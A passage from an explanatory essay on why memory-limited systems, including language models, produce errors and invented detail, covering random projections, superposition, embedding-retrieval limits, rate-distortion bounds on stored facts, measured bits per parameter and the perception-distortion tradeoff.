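Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y, so every squared distance changes by at most a fraction ε. The formula for m does not include the original number of dimensions.

The map can be a suitably rescaled random projection. Such a projection rarely changes the length of a given line by more than the tolerance, and larger changes become rarer as it keeps more dimensions. There are n(n − 1)/2 lines joining n points. Once m is large enough, the chances of failure for all these lines add up to less than one, so at least one projection must work for all of them.

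scikit-learn's *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections*, a page from the manual of a widely used software library, gives a version with explicit constants:

m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million points and a tolerance of 10 per cent, this comes to about 11,800 dimensions, whether the points started with 20,000 coordinates or 20 billion. The page also reports a trial in which a random projection reduced 300 newsgroup posts from 130,107 word frequencies each to 1,000 numbers each. The ratio of new to old squared distances between posts averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

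Three hundred points can fit into 299 dimensions with no distortion, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. But finding that exact map requires the points themselves, whereas one can draw a random projection before seeing any data.

The lemma cannot be improved much. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proved that for nearly every tolerance of interest, some sets of points need about as many dimensions as the lemma gives, whatever map is used. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the remaining cases, using a construction that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found. Up to a constant factor, the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is the smallest of n − 1, log(2 + ε²n)/ε², and the original dimension.

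Jain counts bits separately from dimensions. Suppose a system must store n points so that it can later recover how closely any two of them align, to within ε. In high dimensions, the number of bits required grows as n times the last of those three quantities. Rounding each coordinate in the obvious way would take more bits, so finding the right number of dimensions does not settle how many bits to use for them.

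The lemma's guarantee covers only distances, but the individual word frequencies in those newsgroup posts may also be recoverable. Each post uses only a small fraction of the 130,107 words, so most of its frequencies are zero. With enough measurements, that can be enough to recover all of them exactly.

A decoder can recover a list of 1,000 numbers from two measurements if all but one of the numbers are zero. The first measurement is the sum of the entries, and the second is the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. If the list has a 6 at position 15, the measurements are 6 and 90. The first gives the value of the nonzero entry, and dividing 90 by 6 gives its position.

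Candès, Romberg and Tao proved in *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2004) that a signal with many non-zero entries can also be recovered from far fewer measurements than it has entries, though the number of measurements must be somewhat larger than the number of non-zero entries. If the measurements are random samples of the signal's frequencies, the decoder can almost always recover the signal exactly by choosing, among all the signals that fit the measurements, the one whose entries have the smallest total size. Engineers call this method compressed sensing and use it in medical scanners.

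The small example also shows how recovery can go wrong. A list with a 3 at position 10 and another 3 at position 20 produces the same two measurements, 6 and 90. A decoder that assumes a single non-zero entry will report a 6 at position 15, where the actual entry is zero. This confabulation requires both a shortage of dimensions and, here, a false assumption. A third measurement, which multiplies each entry by the square of its position, would expose the mistake, because it comes to 1,500 for the actual list and 1,350 for the reported one.

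### Two-dimensional plots of cells

Biologists can measure how active thousands of genes are in each of many cells. To plot the results, they usually reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions and then to two, using programs such as t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep each cell near its closest neighbours. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* calls this kind of workflow the de facto standard.

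Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested what these plots preserve. For several sets of mouse cells, they listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and again in the plot. They scored the mismatch from 0, for identical lists, to 1, for lists with nothing in common. The average score was consistently above 0.7, which means a typical cell kept fewer than half of its 30 neighbours.

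To test distances, they picked out groups of three to eight cells in which every cell was equally far from every other. In some groups the cells were all close together and in others all far apart, but the plot scattered both kinds in the same way. Plotting also raised the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group by a factor of between 4 and 200. Some of this distortion is unavoidable, because four points can be equally far from one another in three dimensions, at the corners of a tetrahedron, but not on a flat page.

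Chari and Pachter also write that preserving distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 per cent would require at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Their figure equals 8 ln n/ε², a number of dimensions that is always enough but not always necessary. Points along a straight line, for example, need only one. The tetrahedron is a better argument against two dimensions, because four points in a plane cannot all be the same distance apart.

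Some of the plots suggested structure that was absent from the full data. One dataset combined cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb. After one method of preparation, cells from the two conditions were well mixed in the full data but looked more separate in the plot. Another method produced completely separate populations in the full data, which the plot blended. Chari and Pachter also took points scattered evenly at random and had UMAP place them in a plot it had already fitted to real cells. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells.

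They also wrote a program, Picasso, that forces cells into any outline, including an elephant. By their measures, the elephant plot preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and they concluded that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures were based on distances. They instead tested whether a cell's neighbours in the plot were of the same type. On this test, t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90 per cent and the elephant plot below 62 per cent. However, every method preserved fewer than 40 per cent of the cells' exact neighbours. The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated cells with known types gave the same outcome.

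Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should trust them blindly. Lause and colleagues would use the plots to form hypotheses and then check them against the full data, while Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive even for exploration.

This one technique produces all three kinds of result. The missing neighbours are lost detail, and the altered distances give wrong answers if a reader measures them on the plot. The pattern in the random points is invented, but it looks as definite as a real one. It came from the cells UMAP had already processed, much as an 8 from elsewhere on the page replaced a 6 in the Xerox scans. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that can warn readers by marking where a plot has separated neighbours or pushed distant points together.

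### More features than dimensions

Neural networks compensate for a shortage of dimensions partly by letting their representations overlap. At each stage, a language model represents a piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The width may be a few thousand, while the vocabulary alone can exceed 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how such overlap can work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

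The network gives each feature of the input its own direction. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles, so only two features can be read without interfering with each other. But five features can share the plane if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is fully active and the others are absent, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81, which the network turns into zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes the false signals but also weakens the true one. The arrangement works well as long as few features are active at once.

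Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured how the resulting errors depend on width in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained small networks to squeeze lists of up to 10,240 features through a narrow layer and then reproduce the lists. Some features occurred often and others rarely. They used a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the network's weights to control how much the features overlapped.

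With little overlap, the networks kept the most common features and returned zero for the rest, so the error depended on how often the missing features came up. With strong overlap, the networks represented all the features, and the error came from interference between them. When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the error. Up to about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps that small, or roughly 500,000 for a width of 1,000. This relationship between width and error held for many different patterns of common and rare features, but not when the frequencies fell off very steeply.

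Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). The squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/m. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the exponent of −1 found in the small networks. An earlier theory also predicts an error proportional to 1/m, from averaging out noise, so the match alone doesn't show that superposition is the cause. But that theory mainly applies to networks with capacity to spare, and the overlaps are separate evidence for superposition.

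When a network drops a rare feature, it outputs zero for that feature even when the feature is present. This omission misleads in the same way as a timetable that leaves out a real train. Interference has the opposite effect and produces small nonzero outputs for absent features. That is closer to invention, but the experiments measured average prediction error and did not count false statements. Prediction error does not always lead to a false statement, because a model can give the right next word a slightly lower probability than it should and still write that word.

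These results partly support the claim in step 5 that errors can be reduced but never eliminated. Interference shrinks as networks get wider, but some always remains while the features outnumber the dimensions. Even at unlimited width, the fitted prediction error of the language models does not reach zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that this remaining error may come from the unpredictability of language, since a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways.

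### Searching with vectors of fixed length

Chatbots often rely on a search engine to fetch documents they have not memorised. Many such engines turn each document and query into a vector, called an embedding, and return the k documents whose embeddings best match the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that if embeddings have too few dimensions, some combinations of k documents cannot be returned for any query.

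Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query should return exactly that set. Suppose also that each document in the set has to outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ, on a scale where scores run from −1 to 1. Queries that call for different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them do not overlap, and only so many of these fit into a space of d dimensions. It follows that

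d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. With γ = 0.1, returning every pair from a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions, and returning every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

This result depends on the margin γ. Without it, four dimensions would be enough to return every pair from any number of documents. The documents could lie along the closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), where for any two points there is a direction in which those two are farther out than all the rest. But as more documents are added to the curve, the differences between their scores become tiny, and the engine needs more digits to tell them apart. The theorem therefore restricts dimensions and precision together, which is close to a limit on bits.

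Weller and colleagues tested what is achievable in practice by having an optimisation program adjust the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without using any text. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the program could no longer return every pair of documents. One hundred documents took more than 18 dimensions, against a theoretical minimum of 4. Extending the trend, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions would fail beyond about 250 million documents.

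A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short documents that each list things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the correct documents into their first 100 results. When the test contained only the 46 documents, the best model still put fewer than 60 per cent of the correct ones in its first two results.

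The theorem does not explain that last failure. With direct optimisation, 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents, and the models tested had at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues accept that other weaknesses must be involved. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, so unfamiliar material is not the main one. The documents contained everything needed, because the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it was given them with all 46 documents. An older keyword-matching method, which in effect has a dimension for every word, came close to a perfect score on the full test. On the small version, its score fell by 89 per cent when synonyms replaced the words in the documents.

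In LIMIT, a search engine set to return two documents returns two however poorly they match, so it lists the wrong people when it might have returned nothing. But it can only choose from existing documents, so it cannot make one up.

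## How much error a shortage of memory forces

Counting states shows only that a memory with too few bits must lump some cases together. Shannon's theory of lossy compression also gives the lowest error rate that a given number of bits allows for a system that has to answer every question. This is the main mathematical support for step 3, the inference from lost detail to wrong output.

### The rate-distortion function

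Suppose a firm gives each of its 1,000 employees a random one-digit door code. A decimal digit takes about 3.32 bits, so storing every code exactly takes about 3,320 bits. A system with only 640 bits, or 0.64 bits per code, will get some of them wrong if it always answers.

To find out how many, let the distortion be 0 for a right digit and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average distortion is the share of wrong answers. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per item that keep the average distortion at or below a chosen level D:

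R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

X is the true item, an employee's digit, and X̂ is the digit the decoder returns. p(x̂ | x) is the probability of the output x̂ when the truth is x, so it describes how the encoder and decoder together garble each digit. d is the distortion, and E[d(X, X̂)] is its average. I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits the output gives about the truth. The formula gives the fewest bits needed by any way of garbling the digits that stays within the permitted error. Shannon proved that no code can beat this minimum, and that codes for long lists can come arbitrarily close to it.

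For K equally likely answers, the minimum works out as

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

for any D between 0 and 1 − 1/K, which is the error rate of blind guessing. Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D.

A counting argument explains the three terms. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of door codes, so telling them all apart takes log₂ 10 bits per code. If a fraction D of the answers may be wrong, one stored list can stand for every list that differs from it in 1,000 × D places. There are about 2 to the power 1,000 × h(D) ways to choose those places, and nine possible wrong digits for each place. To get the formula, we divide the number of possible lists by the number that one stored list can cover, take the base-2 logarithm, and divide by the 1,000 codes.

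With ten possible answers, *The Cost of Compression* calculates these values:

| Bits per code | Lowest possible share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 3.32 | 0% |
| 3.20 | 1.1% |
| 2.56 | 9.6% |
| 1.60 | 27.5% |
| 0.64 | 53.1% |
| 0.16 | 73.4% |

With no bits at all, the system guesses and is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

At 0.64 bits per code, the best possible system gets about 469 of the 1,000 codes right. Storing as many codes as fit and guessing the rest would get only about 273 right, because the 640 bits hold 192 codes without error and guessing the other 808 would add about 81.

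The better method treats the list as a whole. Encoder and decoder agree in advance on 2⁶⁴⁰ random lists of 1,000 digits. The encoder finds the one that matches the true list in the most places, and stores only its number. A list picked blindly would match in about 100 places, but the best of so many will match in nearly 470. (No computer could search that many lists, so this shows what is possible without being a practical method.)

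A system like this is equally reliable on every code because R(D) is convex. If its answers were identifiably more reliable for some employees than for others, it would need more bits to get the same number right. When only the number of right answers counts, the most efficient memory therefore provides no way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

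*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo) applies this theory to a system that learns some facts and never sees others. There are N possible questions, each with K possible answers. The right answers are random, so knowing one doesn't help with another. The system sees the answers to M of the questions and stores at most B bits about them. It must then answer a question picked at random from all N.

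If the system never saw the answer, its memory holds no information about that answer. The system can do no better than guess, so it is wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/K.

If it did see the answer, its memory limits its accuracy. A memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers, and decoding cannot add any, so the average is at most B/M bits per answer. Let δ(r), the inverse of the rate-distortion function, be the lowest error possible at r bits per answer. The error on the facts it saw is then at least δ(B/M).

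A random question belongs to the seen group with probability M/N and to the unseen group otherwise, so

error ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

If B/M is at least log₂ K, the first term is zero and only the unseen questions cause errors. Below that, the system must make mistakes even about facts it has seen. The bound can be achieved almost exactly when M is large. It assumes that the system can identify which questions it has seen without using any memory. Storing that information would leave fewer bits for the answers.

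For example, take 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each and a memory of 160 bits. A system that has seen only 50 of the answers can recall them with about 1 per cent error, but it has to guess the rest, so its error over all 5,000 questions is 89 per cent. If it has seen all 5,000 answers and spreads its memory over them, it gets 83 per cent wrong. Its overall error is lower because having a little information about every answer is better than guessing most of them.

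Wang and colleagues contrast this with a selective system, which stores some facts well and ignores the rest, and point out that it need not get worse as it sees more. But with these numbers, a system that stores 48 facts exactly and guesses the rest stays at 89 per cent error however much it sees, which is worse than a system that spreads its memory across all the facts. The shape of the curve makes this true in general. As long as every question must be answered and a wrong answer is penalised no more than a blank, the ideal system gains nothing by storing a few facts exactly.

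### Adding facts to language models

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They made up random names, gave each a random digit, and trained existing language models on 512 to 28,672 of these pairs. Each pair appeared in two training sentences. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters whose size depends on a number called the rank. They used the rank as a stand-in for memory.

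These are the percentages of wrong answers for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, when asked directly about the facts it had trained on:

| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 70.4 | 88.4 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 38.2 | 86.2 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 71.2 |

Every figure is an average over three runs. The error rate rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters delayed the rise. Three other models, all with at least 30 billion parameters, behaved similarly at rank 16. With 8,192 facts, their error rates were between 29 and 43 per cent, and with 28,672 facts, they were all above 80 per cent.

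One of these was a DeepSeek model, which was also tested on reworded questions. At 512 facts, it was wrong 3.5 per cent of the time on direct questions, 15 per cent on paraphrases, and 19 per cent when the question expressed the relation differently. The reworded questions required the same digits as the direct ones, so a shortage of bits cannot explain the difference. The model had stored most of the digits it got wrong on reworded questions, but failed to use them when the wording changed. On names that were not in its training data, it was wrong about 90 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing.

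The theory also predicts that structure saves memory. If ten questions all depend on one underlying digit, a system needs to store only that digit. In the test, 8,192 independent questions produced 44.7 per cent error, while the same number of questions in groups of ten produced 9.1 per cent. But structure helped less than predicted. With 28,672 grouped questions, the system had only 2,868 independent digits to store, but the error was 56.3 per cent, higher than for 8,192 independent questions. Evidently, the difficulty depended on the number of questions as well as the number of digits.

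A more basic doubt is whether the adapters were short of memory at all. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of such adapters by training them on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and checking how many fewer bits it then took to describe each sequence. Most of their adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters attached only to a model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, held less, and on one small Qwen model they held 0.53 bits per parameter.

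Wang and colleagues also used only attention layers. Based on the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, a rank-4 adapter on the layers they chose has about 3.1 million parameters. At 0.53 bits per parameter, it could store about 1.6 million bits. Storing 8,192 random digits takes about 27,000 bits, yet this adapter got 70 per cent of the digits wrong.

Too little training is a likelier cause, since each fact came up only 16 to 20 times. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter can store facts coarsely even when it has plenty of room. They hid 36 random eight-digit numbers in the training data of an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. Each number is worth 26.4 bits, so all 36 come to less than 1,000 bits. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared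 16 times.

Adapters can hold only a limited amount of information. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that they fill up under a fixed training set-up, and that a higher rank moves the point at which they do. But this limit depends on training as well as size. Tan and colleagues found that some adapters, when given several times more data than they could hold, ended up with no measurable memory of any of it.

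Wang and colleagues say that rank is only a proxy for B, that real knowledge has much more structure than random digits, and that their results do not show that models use anything like an ideal code. Their experiments show that a model can see a fact in training and still get it wrong, but not that finite memory was the reason.

### If the system may stay silent

The bound assumes that the system answers every question. The experiments used the same rule and counted any reply without a digit as wrong, so a model that said "I don't know" would have scored no better than one that made up a digit.

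Without this rule, a shortage of memory no longer forces any false answers. A calculation from standard theory shows this, under the same assumption as the bound, that the system needs no memory to record which facts it kept. With the same 1,000 door codes and 640 bits, the system can store the codes of the first 192 employees on the list exactly, which takes 638 bits. It gives the code when asked about one of these employees and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It answers about 19 per cent of the questions, all correctly.

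| What the system does with 640 bits | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the best code and always answers | 469 | 531 | 0 |
| Keeps 192 codes exactly and guesses the rest | 273 | 727 | 0 |
| Keeps 192 codes exactly and is silent on the rest | 192 | 0 | 808 |

A system that must never give a false answer, but may stay silent on a share s of the questions, needs (1 − s) log₂ K bits per fact. This is also a rate-distortion function. Only the distortion measure has changed, and it now permits a blank but not a wrong digit. *The Cost of Compression* gives a formula for abstention that also yields zero error here. A system that stays silent whenever it has nothing stored also avoids errors about facts it never saw, so both terms of the bound are zero.

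By staying silent, the system gives up 277 of the 469 right answers it could have given. This is still better than always answering if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The system could also give vague answers, like the memory that kept three digits of each room label. With 640 bits, it could record whether the code is odd or even for 640 employees.

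Step 3 therefore holds only if the system must answer every question in full. A system with too few bits will always miss some right answers, but it need not give false ones if it can decline to answer or answer only in part. The calculation overstates how well a system that stays silent when it lacks an answer would do, since recognising which questions it has the answers to would normally take memory too.

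### How many bits a language model stores

How much this matters for chatbots depends on how many bits they have for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried to measure this by inventing biographies for up to 20 million people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which came to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models from scratch on these texts and measured the probability each model gave the right details. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date carried about 16 bits. A model has stored all 16 bits if it gives the right date a probability of 1, and none if it gives every date the same probability.

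When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models of very different shapes and sizes, from a million to half a billion parameters. The knowledge was also usable, since models that had practised questions and answers about half of the people could mostly answer questions about the other half. At this rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

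Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure by training models on random sequences, a method that Tan and colleagues later used. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. As they gave a model more sequences, the total it memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no data. They describe their figures as lower bounds because training might not find the best way to store the data.

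*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up this work as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 for small models that had to memorise random labels.

The newest measurement is again close to 2 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, these models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The paper's headline result, that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width, sounds much more generous, but it excludes the table that holds a vector for each name. In the largest test, this table contained 99 per cent of the parameters.

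Basareh and colleagues also found that whether structure saves memory depends on how well the model is trained. When they tuned only two training settings, facts that followed from other facts needed models as wide as random facts did. When they tuned more settings, the structured facts fitted into smaller models.

### Why the memory for a given fact is smaller

At 2 bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 420 million random ten-digit phone numbers. No chatbot of that size stores anything like that many, because the 2-bit figure applies to a model trained only to memorise, with 1,000 exposures to each fact. The effective memory for a particular body of facts, meaning the bits the model uses to store them, can be far smaller.

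One reason is that most facts appear fewer than 1,000 times in the training text. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was biographies of people who were hardly ever mentioned again, the models' capacity for the facts in the remaining eighth fell by a further factor of 20. If a seven-billion-parameter model lost as much, it would have room for about ten million phone numbers.

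Two further tests suggest that the loss came from competition during training, not from a lack of parameters. With 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful biography, much as a web page comes with the name of its site, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

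Differences in exposure also help explain why estimates of the model size needed for a given body of facts vary so much. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the share of facts a model memorises drops sharply as the number of facts grows. It estimated that memorising Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues object that recall in that study kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

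Facts also have to share the model's capacity with everything else it learns. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give two reasons why random facts get little of it. Developers train models in ways that discourage pure memorisation, since a model that memorises noise does worse on new text. Training also favours general skills such as grammar and reasoning, because they improve the model's predictions on nearly every page, while one person's phone number improves them on almost none.

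Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, split the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts: general rules, facts that no rule predicts, and traces of which examples happened to be in the data. If the total has a limit, more of one part leaves less room for the others. A model can therefore learn the rules well and still lack room for the facts. In their experiments, training on additional facts that followed from rules did not necessarily make a model better at telling true basic facts from false ones, though the competition between rules and facts affected larger models less.

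Morris and colleagues saw a related shift when they trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then held less about particular passages and began to do better on text they had not seen. As in Chiang's thought experiment, they kept regularities at the expense of detail.

The kind of training also affects how much a model stores. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary training on written answers with a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. They planted secret two-digit codes in both sets of training data. Ordinary training stored 92 per cent of the codes' bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model so rarely guessed the right code that there was almost nothing to reward.

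Large models may have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts in the test, and many of their errors were failures of recall. Letting a model reason before it answered recovered a substantial share of the facts it had otherwise failed to recall. Lossy compression can't explain these failures, since the information was still there. However, the test covered only one set of facts, and a model that has stored nearly all of them may still lack room for other information, such as a list of phone numbers.

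## Why lost detail comes back as invented detail

After the encoder discards detail, the decoder determines whether the gap shows up as a blur, a blank, or a crisp detail that the original never had. Step 4 of the argument, the move from wrong output to confident invention, therefore depends on how the decoder works.

### One value and nothing stored

Suppose a value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the encoder stores nothing about it. The decoder still has to output a number. If it always outputs 0, it is off by 1 every time, so its mean squared error is 1, the lowest any rule can achieve. But 0 never occurs in the data, so anyone who knows the data can tell that 0 was not the original value.

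If the decoder instead picks +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, every answer is a value that could have been true. Half the answers are right and half are off by 2, so the mean squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The encoder is the same in both cases, so the decoder alone determines whether the output is a visible compromise or a definite answer that is wrong half the time.

A decoder that always answers +1 also has an error of 2. Each answer looks real on its own, but a long run of them does not, because it never contains a −1. Realism in this sense is therefore a property of the outputs as a whole.

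### What realism costs

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied the same choice in image restoration. A program starts from a damaged picture y, which may be noisy, blurred or shrunk, and outputs an estimate x̂ of the original x. They measure perceptual quality as

d(p_X, p_X̂)

where p_X is the distribution of real images, p_X̂ is the distribution of the program's outputs, and d is a measure of difference that equals zero when the two match. Lower values mean more realism. The formula doesn't compare an output with its own original, so a program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would get a perfect score.

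The definition corresponds to a test in which a judge sees one picture and has to say whether it is real or a program's output. If the two are equally likely, the best possible judge is right with probability

½ + ½ d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the three decoders above, this gives:

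| Decoder | Mean squared error | How often the best judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Always answers +1 | 2 | 75% |
| Tosses a coin | 2 | 50% |

The perception-distortion function gives the greatest realism possible at each level of error:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), over all p(x̂ | y) with E[Δ(x, x̂)] ≤ D

Δ can be any measure of distortion. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that the curve is convex for most choices of d. Therefore, when either accuracy or realism is near its best achievable level, improving it slightly requires a large loss in the other. The trade-off tends to be milder for distortion measures that capture the meaning of a picture, and it disappears if the damaged picture fully determines the original.

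The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged picture, weighted by their probability. Averaging several sharp images usually produces a blurred one. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy pictures of handwritten digits mixed with some blank squares, and the averages were blurry. Choosing the single most probable picture avoided the blur. But all the blanks are identical, which makes a blank the likeliest single picture, so this method returned more and more blanks as they added noise and mostly failed by leaving digits out.

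A program can always achieve perfect realism by picking one of the possible originals at random, in proportion to its probability. Statisticians call this posterior sampling. Let m be the average of the possible originals. The true original and the sampled one are independent draws with the same average, so

E[(x − x̂)²] = E[(x − m)²] + E[(x̂ − m)²] = 2 E[(x − m)²]

and E[(x − m)²] is the error of the blurred estimate. Perfect realism therefore never has to cost more than a doubling of squared error.

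Making estimates look like real data can raise the error by much less than a factor of two. Suppose the original is a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement adds noise of the same size. The best estimate is half the measurement, with a mean squared error of 0.5. These estimates cluster too closely around zero to look like real data. Dividing the measurement by √2 instead of 2 restores the right spread and raises the error only to 0.59. The full doubling is unavoidable when no information about the original survives, as in the example of +1 and −1.

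### Compression with a demand for realism

In compression, the designer chooses the encoder as well as the decoder. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a realism requirement to the rate-distortion function:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

"Rethinking Lossy Compression: The Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff" proves that R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞) for squared error. Here R is the minimum bit rate, D is the allowed error, 0 means that the outputs must be perfectly realistic, and ∞ means that they need not look real. Allowing twice the squared error therefore makes perfect realism possible without using more bits.

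They illustrated this with 98 pairs of encoders and decoders trained on handwritten digits. At two bits per image, an encoder can distinguish only four cases, although there are ten digits. The pairs trained only for low error produced four different outputs, which looked poor. The pairs also trained for realism produced convincing digits, all distinct, but most were not the digit in the original image.

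The price of realism depends on how strictly one defines it, as Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, explain. Their formulas give these squared errors for numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1:

| Bits per number | No realism required | Each number realistic | Whole sequence realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
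| 1 | 0.250 | 0.268 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

The last column applies when the statistics of the entire output sequence must match those of a real one and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. Under those conditions, the doubling is exact.

A designer can get realistic output by pairing an ordinary encoder, built only for low error, with a decoder that uses posterior sampling. Mixing this output with the blurred output of a low-error decoder gives the best possible compromises between low error and realism. The same stored file can therefore work with a decoder that blurs or one that adds invented detail. However, if each number only has to look real by itself, requiring realism can also change what the best encoder keeps. When bits are scarce, an encoder built for low error may give none to the weakest components of a signal, such as fine texture, whereas one that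 must also meet the realism requirement gives some to every component.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, built a program that compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to as few as 16 bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 pictures, so the decoder has to supply nearly everything. As they reduced the number of bits, an AI judge's scores for recognisable and natural content barely changed, while its scores for agreement with the original fell steadily. Other programs produced deformed objects when pushed below their usual range of bitrates. Convincing invention therefore takes both a shortage of information and a decoder with a good model of real pictures.

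### Uncertainty in the error

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, describe the trade-off in terms of uncertainty. They take the error x̂ − x and ask how unpredictable it is to someone who has seen the damaged picture y. Their measure is the entropy power,

N = e^(2h/n) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy of the error given y, in a version for continuous quantities that uses natural logarithms, and n is the number of values in the image. For a single number from a bell curve, N equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original itself, given y. It measures how much remains unknown about the original, whatever program restores it.

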